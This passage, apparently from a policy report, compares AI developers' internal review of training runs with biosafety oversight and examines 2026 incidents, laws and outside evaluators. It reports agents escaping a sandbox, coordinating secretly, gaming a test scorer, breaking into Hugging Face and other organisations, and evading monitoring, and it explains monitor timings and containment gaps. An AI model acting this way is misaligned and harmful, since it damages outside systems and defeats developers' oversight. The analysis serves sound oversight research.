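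Another employee then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it.

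It is less clear how far any of this binds OpenAI. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still writing a framework to codify them. In November it said it had introduced safety cases as a process, so it was apparently already doing at least some of this work. But OpenAI describes the process only in blog posts and can change it at any time. The safety-case guidelines also include no penalty for a run that goes ahead without a safety case, whereas an institution can lose its funding under the NIH Guidelines.

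The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but doubted that it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the vetoes would not all be held at one level of management. He wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehavior as an incident even if it was blocked, much as NIH hopes to collect reports of near-misses.

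He also worries that safety cases that list the ways a model could go wrong can miss unforeseen problems, as the lists of dangerous pathogens can. This objection could also be raised against OpenAI's monitoring, which is meant to catch known types of misbehaviour under the guidelines.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, raises a harder objection about the burden of proof. He thinks OpenAI has assumed that reinforcement learning must go ahead and that the company's job is to minimize incidents. He believes a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. No biosafety committee demands a guarantee that a virus will never escape, so Heelan's standard is stricter than the one American laboratories follow. But a committee can compare a proposed experiment with decades of similar work, while OpenAI has much less past work to compare with.

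### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic changed its policy in the opposite direction. Earlier versions contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

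The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite explains the reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers could easily think Anthropic had promised to pause even if other developers carried on, and the author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The author also thinks some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

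GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic uses the new policy and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both judgments can be true. A pledge that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure offered little protection, but the people who relied on it still had reason to feel misled. American universities rarely face the same dilemma, because a laboratory's rivals usually have to wait for committee review too.

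The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Anthropic presents those plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work, and its assessments of danger in Risk Reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors.

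Anthropic judges its own progress on the roadmap. In April, it recorded that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders could in principle check whether it did both, but neither shows that a model became safer. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

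Version 3.2, from April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Because the Trust approves the reviewers, Anthropic has less control over who reviews its reports than a hospital has when it picks a company to run its biosafety committee.

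A Risk Report can inform any of the four decision points, but Anthropic now has no threshold at which it must stop training regardless of what its competitors do. It can still choose to stop. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company says it made independently of any safety incidents. Without a fixed rule, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will pause or tell whether it should have paused earlier. The company also went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months, while NIH put its draft biosafety policy out for public comment first.

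### One training run, step by step

Suppose that OpenAI has pretrained a successor to Astra and wants to start a large reinforcement learning run in which the model uses software tools to solve programming problems. We assume that OpenAI follows its September guidelines in full, and we compare this hypothetical run with the mouse-adapted coronavirus experiment at NYU Langone.

Biosafety reviews and reviews of AI training runs both start with a document from the people who want to do the work. A virologist can start from NIH's risk groups, but a training team has no such classification and has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. In August, OpenAI addressed this by holding back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones and watched how the models behaved. This should catch many problems, but OpenAI says that each new level of capability brings new complexity,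 so the larger run could still produce behaviour that the smaller ones did not.

At the university, expert members read the protocol and question it. At OpenAI, one employee is assigned to argue against the safety case in writing. NIH doesn't require such a role, but it is a good idea because a reviewer who has to find faults is harder to blame for finding them. Arguing against a safety case still takes some courage. In November 2026, or shortly afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are not neutral, but if they are right, some of the dissents will be milder than their writers would like.

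A single reviewer at OpenAI can stop a training run, whereas a biosafety committee votes, so its other members can outvote one who has concerns. However, a biosafety committee must include two people from outside the institution, while the three named reviewers at OpenAI are all senior employees.

One of the three reviewers may also be responsible for the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the senior managers in charge of training, such as the head or vice-president of research, must answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. NIH would not let a scientist review her own project. The conflict does less harm at OpenAI because a research head who wants the run can't override the other two reviewers, but only those two might stop it against her wishes.

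Once work starts, OpenAI monitors it much more closely than a university does, where a laboratory may go months between inspections. In the system OpenAI described in August, software inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

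Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the model could continue for about an hour. The final step is faster. OpenAI now has a "control room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An hour is very little time in a virology laboratory, but a model that can attack computers might do a lot of damage in that time. OpenAI's other protection is to keep the training environment off the live internet.

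The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor all training runs that used tools.

If a security engineer finds a flaw in the sandbox halfway through a training run, OpenAI should immediately start its plan for pausing every run that relied on that sandbox, because the safety case assumed it was sound. At a university, a discovery that weakens one laboratory's protocol doesn't automatically stop similar work in other laboratories.

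The September guidelines no longer apply when training ends. The model then needs another safety review before employees can use it, and a further review before release. During internal use, it often has access to the internet, company messages and internal code. If the model has reached High capability, the *Preparedness Framework* also requires adequate safeguards before deployment.

### What developers publish about their reviews

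OpenAI has promised to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release. This promise does not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally or decides not to release. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI should also publish the conclusions of its investigations into serious incidents, its account of what went wrong and the changes it makes, and should tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible.

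Under the guidelines, as 卜 describes them, only internal oversight bodies and auditors receive the safety case itself, and nobody has to publish the dissent or any veto. Outside assessors who started work under agreements of November 2026 will examine some of OpenAI's training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases", in the company's words (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But the public would have no minutes to request to find out whether the head of safety had objected to a particular run.

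Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a public record of review, since the policy provides for publishing them with redactions. They contain Anthropic's own assessment of risk, and readers can compare successive reports. Unlike good committee minutes, they give the company's final position but not the discussion behind it.

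## What developers' internal review has done in practice

Evidence of what developers' reviewers do in practice, as opposed to what written procedures require, comes from a few cases in which something went wrong or a company announced that it had stopped work. These cases probably make internal review look worse than it is, because a reviewer who quietly fixes a dangerous plan leaves no public record.

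### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a shared review body before any developer had published the kind of safety policy now in use. In 2023 Microsoft said that the two companies had set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

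According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which covers an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, relied on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

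Earlier reporting partly supports this. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before February 2023, when its disturbing conversation with a New York Times columnist made the front page. This suggests that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India, but the users could not have known whether a board had approved the test. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations about the test.

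If The New Yorker is right, one of the two companies did not wait for the board's review, so the quality of the board's reviews made no difference. Gary Strobel similarly injected Montana State University's elms before asking his biosafety committee. The companies' rule may also have been ambiguous, since Microsoft could have regarded a limited test as not a first release. A rule that required approval before anyone outside the company used a model would have been harder to avoid.

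Internal review can also be rushed. According to the Sun Journal, three people told reporters anonymously that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure in 2024 to hurry through a new testing protocol so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the testing began. This doesn't show that the testers missed a danger, but anyone who found one would have had to report it to colleagues who had already been invited to celebrate the launch.

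### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented test of a developer's internal review is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, apparently to find answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

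OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face incident. The table combines the dates from two of OpenAI's accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Nobody made the significance clear to the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
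| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and investigated |

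Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June 27 alert is the most troubling, because the responders had linked the activity to agents that were communicating without permission. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. OpenAI's software had detected the problem and some employees had understood at least part of it, but the information did not reach the people who could have treated it as a reason to stop.

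The restart on July 7 was another missed opportunity. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, which closed one way out of the sandbox. But it put the same kind of agents back on the same kind of tasks without changing what had led them to look for a way out. By the next day, the agents were exchanging messages again and had reached the internet.

A review before the test might have caught this. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. Training had also rewarded the cheating. Such evidence should lead a reviewer to question whether a training run should continue, or at least whether the resulting model should be tested with its safeguards off.

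The test also had a visible flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the attack, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A reviewer could have asked what a model trained to be persistent would do with a task it could not solve, and whether it had an acceptable way to give up. This is easier to see now than it was in June, and OpenAI looked for the warning signs in its training data with monitors it had improved using lessons from the attack.

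OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the software and instructions it gives its public models could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold, but testing with those protections would have shown less of what the models could do. A virologist studying a dangerous virus has the same problem and has to rely on the laboratory's containment. OpenAI's reviewers were relying on the sandbox in the same way, so they should have given the June 27 alert great weight.

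It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered any of this before the attack. OpenAI reports that its safety governance bodies, including the group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, reviewed the investigation and the repairs afterwards. On June 27, the staff who happened to be on call advised letting the test continue.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Before July it monitored reasoning in many of its major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody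 stopped the test on June 27. The new 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses this weakness more directly than better detection does.

### Who discovered the attack

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the company's agents until July 19, when they were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

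On July 20, OpenAI investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some while responding to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face had therefore discovered the attack first, and OpenAI identified itself as the attacker four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

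OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed its role publicly on July 21. Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on July 29 they found and shut down one more version, which shows that a company can fully stop a model only if it knows everywhere the model is running.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions except where the report said so. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and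 that agents had worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting their cheating.

But Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the observation in late May, the advice of June 27 and the outage of early July. The investigators could check what the agents did during the attack, but the public account of why nobody stopped them earlier comes from OpenAI. In August the company said it was still reviewing that question.

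In July, OpenAI published examples of similar behaviour it had seen while testing another model, which was designed to work for long periods, and explained how it had responded. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI therefore knew that persistence could cause problems, but had difficulty applying what one team had learned to another team's test.

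### How long other disclosures took

The time between an intrusion and its disclosure includes the time the developer takes to discover what its model did and the time it then takes to decide to tell someone. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI discovered its role nine days after Hugging Face's systems were first compromised on July 11, and the public announcement came only one day later.

An earlier incident took longer to become public. On May 26, OpenAI agents in a different research project wrote files to Hugging Face using other people's accounts. OpenAI described this in the technical report three months later, and has found no evidence that it was connected to the July attack. If OpenAI had investigated the incident fully in May, it would have known well before July that its agents would use other people's accounts.

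The Australian Medicare case involved a similar delay. An AI agent entered a Medicare portal on June 18, and the government received a report on September 10, 84 days later. These dates don't show when the developer's staff learned of the intrusion. If they learned of it in September, the monitoring failed, but if they learned of it in June, they withheld information that the government needed to protect its systems.

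Anthropic made its own disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's. Its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this itself, but at least one of the organisations may have waited months to learn of the breach. Anthropic and OpenAI had different policies and review bodies, yet both had believed that their tests were isolated from the outside world.

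OpenAI has since searched its records for more cases. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A total this large suggests that day-to-day review had missed a good deal, although staff may have spotted some of the events at the time. The total does not measure how serious the incidents were, and a failed password attempt might count the same as the copying of private data. The search also makes OpenAI look worse than a developer that has not searched, much as the most candid laboratories looked the most accident-prone when Edward Hammond collected their minutes.

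### When developers stopped work

Developers have also held back valuable work, and these decisions matter as much as the failures when judging internal review. The table lists the main such decisions in 2026 and what preceded each one.

| Work that stopped or slowed | What preceded it | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations (July) | An outage caused by agents | About two days |
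| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face attack and test results for Astra | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | Until August 28 |
| Development of Astra (August) | Internal tests of its cyber abilities | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Breaches during misconfigured tests | Several weeks |
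| Training of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of its behaviour | OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back |

Two of these decisions came from OpenAI's own testing. On August 6 the company concluded, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

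Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was acting on a test result rather than on harm the model had done, which is how a capability threshold is meant to work. However, the decision came 17 days after OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack, when its staff had good reason to be cautious. They might have interpreted the same results more leniently at another time.

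GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of internal testing stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. This is an encouraging contrast with GPT-4o in 2024, because this time OpenAI put the test results ahead of a planned launch.

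Still, OpenAI was already selling an earlier version of Astra, so it gave up less by shelving the new one than it would have by holding back its only flagship. The shelving was also reported about a week after OpenAI paused training because another model had escaped. The reviewers would face a tougher test if there had been no recent incident, a competitor had just released a better model, and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

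Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. On August 18 it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It cited both the attack and Astra's possible Critical abilities, but did not say whether either alone would have been enough.

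OpenAI held its largest planned run longer, restarting it on August 28 once new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. This order suggests that OpenAI judged runs individually, although it might also have given priority to the run it valued most.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The requirements introduced in August had therefore not prevented another escape within a month of the large run's restart. But OpenAI's response was broader, and it was much readier to stop than in June and early July, when it had let one test continue and then restarted its cyber evaluations after two days.

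Anthropic's pause also came after its models had caused incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of August 31, says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. According to the company, only its six-week delay in pretraining new models was unrelated to any incident.

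When developers stopped training, it was usually after something had gone wrong. Internal testing was more effective at holding back a release or slowing the development of a model that had crossed a threshold. One explanation is that developers had a test for hacking ability and a threshold for the results, but no comparable test of whether a sandbox would contain a persistent group of agents. If so, better containment tests should lead to more stops before an incident. Another explanation is that companies scrutinize releases more than experiments because customers, journalists and regulators will see the result. In that case, better tests would not be enough, and developers would also need to require formal approval for experiments, as they do for products.

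Developers could help settle this by publishing how many training runs their reviewers examined, changed, delayed and refused in a year, and how many of those decisions followed an incident. Many changes made before anything had gone wrong would be good evidence that review also works without an incident to prompt it. A handful of refusals among hundreds of runs would not prove that the reviewers were lax, as the biosafety committees' low refusal rates show.

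### How training resumed, and on whose decision

Before OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that allowed them to escape, move between systems and communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

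OpenAI's September search was a more serious attempt to check containment than its repairs in early July, which fixed weaknesses that agents had already used. In September the company looked for other weaknesses and found several, so the search was worthwhile. It cautiously concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. A harder way may still exist, and the agents in July had worked on a difficult problem for days.

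A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research gives another reason for caution. On October 22, the two groups reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

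OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Training had already been running for 22 days, so nobody outside the company could have questioned the decision before it took effect. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times names the person or body that approved it. Somebody presumably had that authority, since OpenAI had promised in August to set clearer internal rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

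OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines three days before training resumed in October, and the restart was an obvious occasion to apply them. The news reports describe security tests and repairs, but do not mention a safety case, a written dissent or a decision by any of the three leaders with a veto.

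## Outside checks on developers' internal review

No outside body had to agree before OpenAI resumed training its frontier models in October 2026. New laws in Europe and three American states require developers to disclose some of their decisions about risk, and the largest American developers have promised to work with outside auditors. But none of these arrangements lets an outsider block a training run before it starts, the way Boston's Public Health Commission can block a BSL-3 experiment.

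### What the laws require

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Decisions it reaches | What developers must disclose | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August | Release in the EU, including risks from developing the model | Technical documents and serious incidents, to the authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
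| California SB 53 | In force since January | Release and extensive internal use | A safety policy and a report on each new model, to the public; incidents and internal risks, to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | A safety policy, to the public; incidents, to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
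| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July; most duties start in January 2028 | Release and extensive internal use | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | $3 million |

Laws in California and Illinois cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer therefore can't avoid these laws by using private money, the way a laboratory can avoid the NIH Guidelines.

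Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law in the country to regulate frontier developers. Large developers must publish a safety policy, and the state can fine them for breaking it, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But a developer can weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, and the state learns about the risks of internal use from summaries that the developer writes.

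From 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the full audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public gets a redacted summary. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

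TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. TechNet has a point, since developers' policies use words like "sufficient" that an auditor would have to interpret. More precise policies would be easier to audit, but an auditor who checks a developer against its own policy could still approve a developer that follows a weak policy. The developer also hires the auditor, so an audit firm has the same reason to please its client as a company that runs biosafety committees for a fee. Giving the state the full report should help, because an official could ask why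 an audit missed a problem that later caused harm.

It is unclear how far the Illinois law applies to training. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a developer's policy must explain how the developer reviews risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The policy must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The listed decisions do not include starting or continuing a training run. Developers must report when a model uses deception to evade their controls, but only if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that was supposed to be isolated, so a developer's lawyers could dispute whether a similar incident must be reported.

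A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face these duties. The maximum EU fine is at least five times as large relative to revenue. In Illinois, developers may worry more about what the audit reveals than about the fine.

California's two 2026 laws on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the assessors. An early draft of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a state register of AI auditors. Both bills may have changed a great deal before they passed, so these drafts are only a rough guide to the final duties. A register would at least let the state exclude an auditor with a record of careless work, which it can't do under SB 53 or by leaving developers to choose their own auditors.

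The EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the code, a signatory must make someone responsible for checking that its risk management works, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose someone from inside or outside for this role.

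Compliance with American federal policy is voluntary for developers. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This access comes too late to affect training and doesn't cover models that developers never release.

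### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

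As written, the accord covers more of the training process than any of the state laws. But it imposes no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what the audit covers, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the findings.

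The accord says that turning these steps into law may make sense later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force", announced on October 4, has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Until then, the accord is useful mainly as a public promise that journalists, investors and courts can cite against a company.

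### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a developer, with access to its models and records. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Some dangers come from a company's own use of a model, and many depend on how well its staff monitor and respond. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

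On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Negotiating the details was harder, and both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

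By November, METR was working inside Anthropic and Apollo had agreed to work inside OpenAI. Their terms differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is impractical or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
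| Publication | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence |

Both evaluators can tell readers when a redaction matters. METR (2026) had already done something similar in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR said that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it accepted that the passage was commercially sensitive. Redacted biosafety minutes usually lack this kind of check, because nobody outside the institution has seen the missing text.

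Outside review has also changed what Anthropic wrote. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes covered in the second version. This is good evidence that the reviewers had some influence on the report, but weaker evidence that they can influence a decision about training, which nobody has yet shown.

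Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company, and says that Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

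Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may not be strictly dependent, but the people who run the joint business would still prefer a favorable report.

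METR is less exposed to this pressure. It announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funding. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, and a developer that disliked a report could choose a different reviewer next time, regardless of who paid for it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

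On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

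Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi, who welcomed all four choices, thought it looked a lot like contract work.

All four agreements cover training or internal testing, which is an improvement on checks at release. But researchers quickly pointed out that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four outside assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it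 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The limits on talking to staff could matter a good deal. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation. An engineer who is not on the list but knows that colleagues ignored an alert therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo in any depth without her employer learning about it. Even then, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

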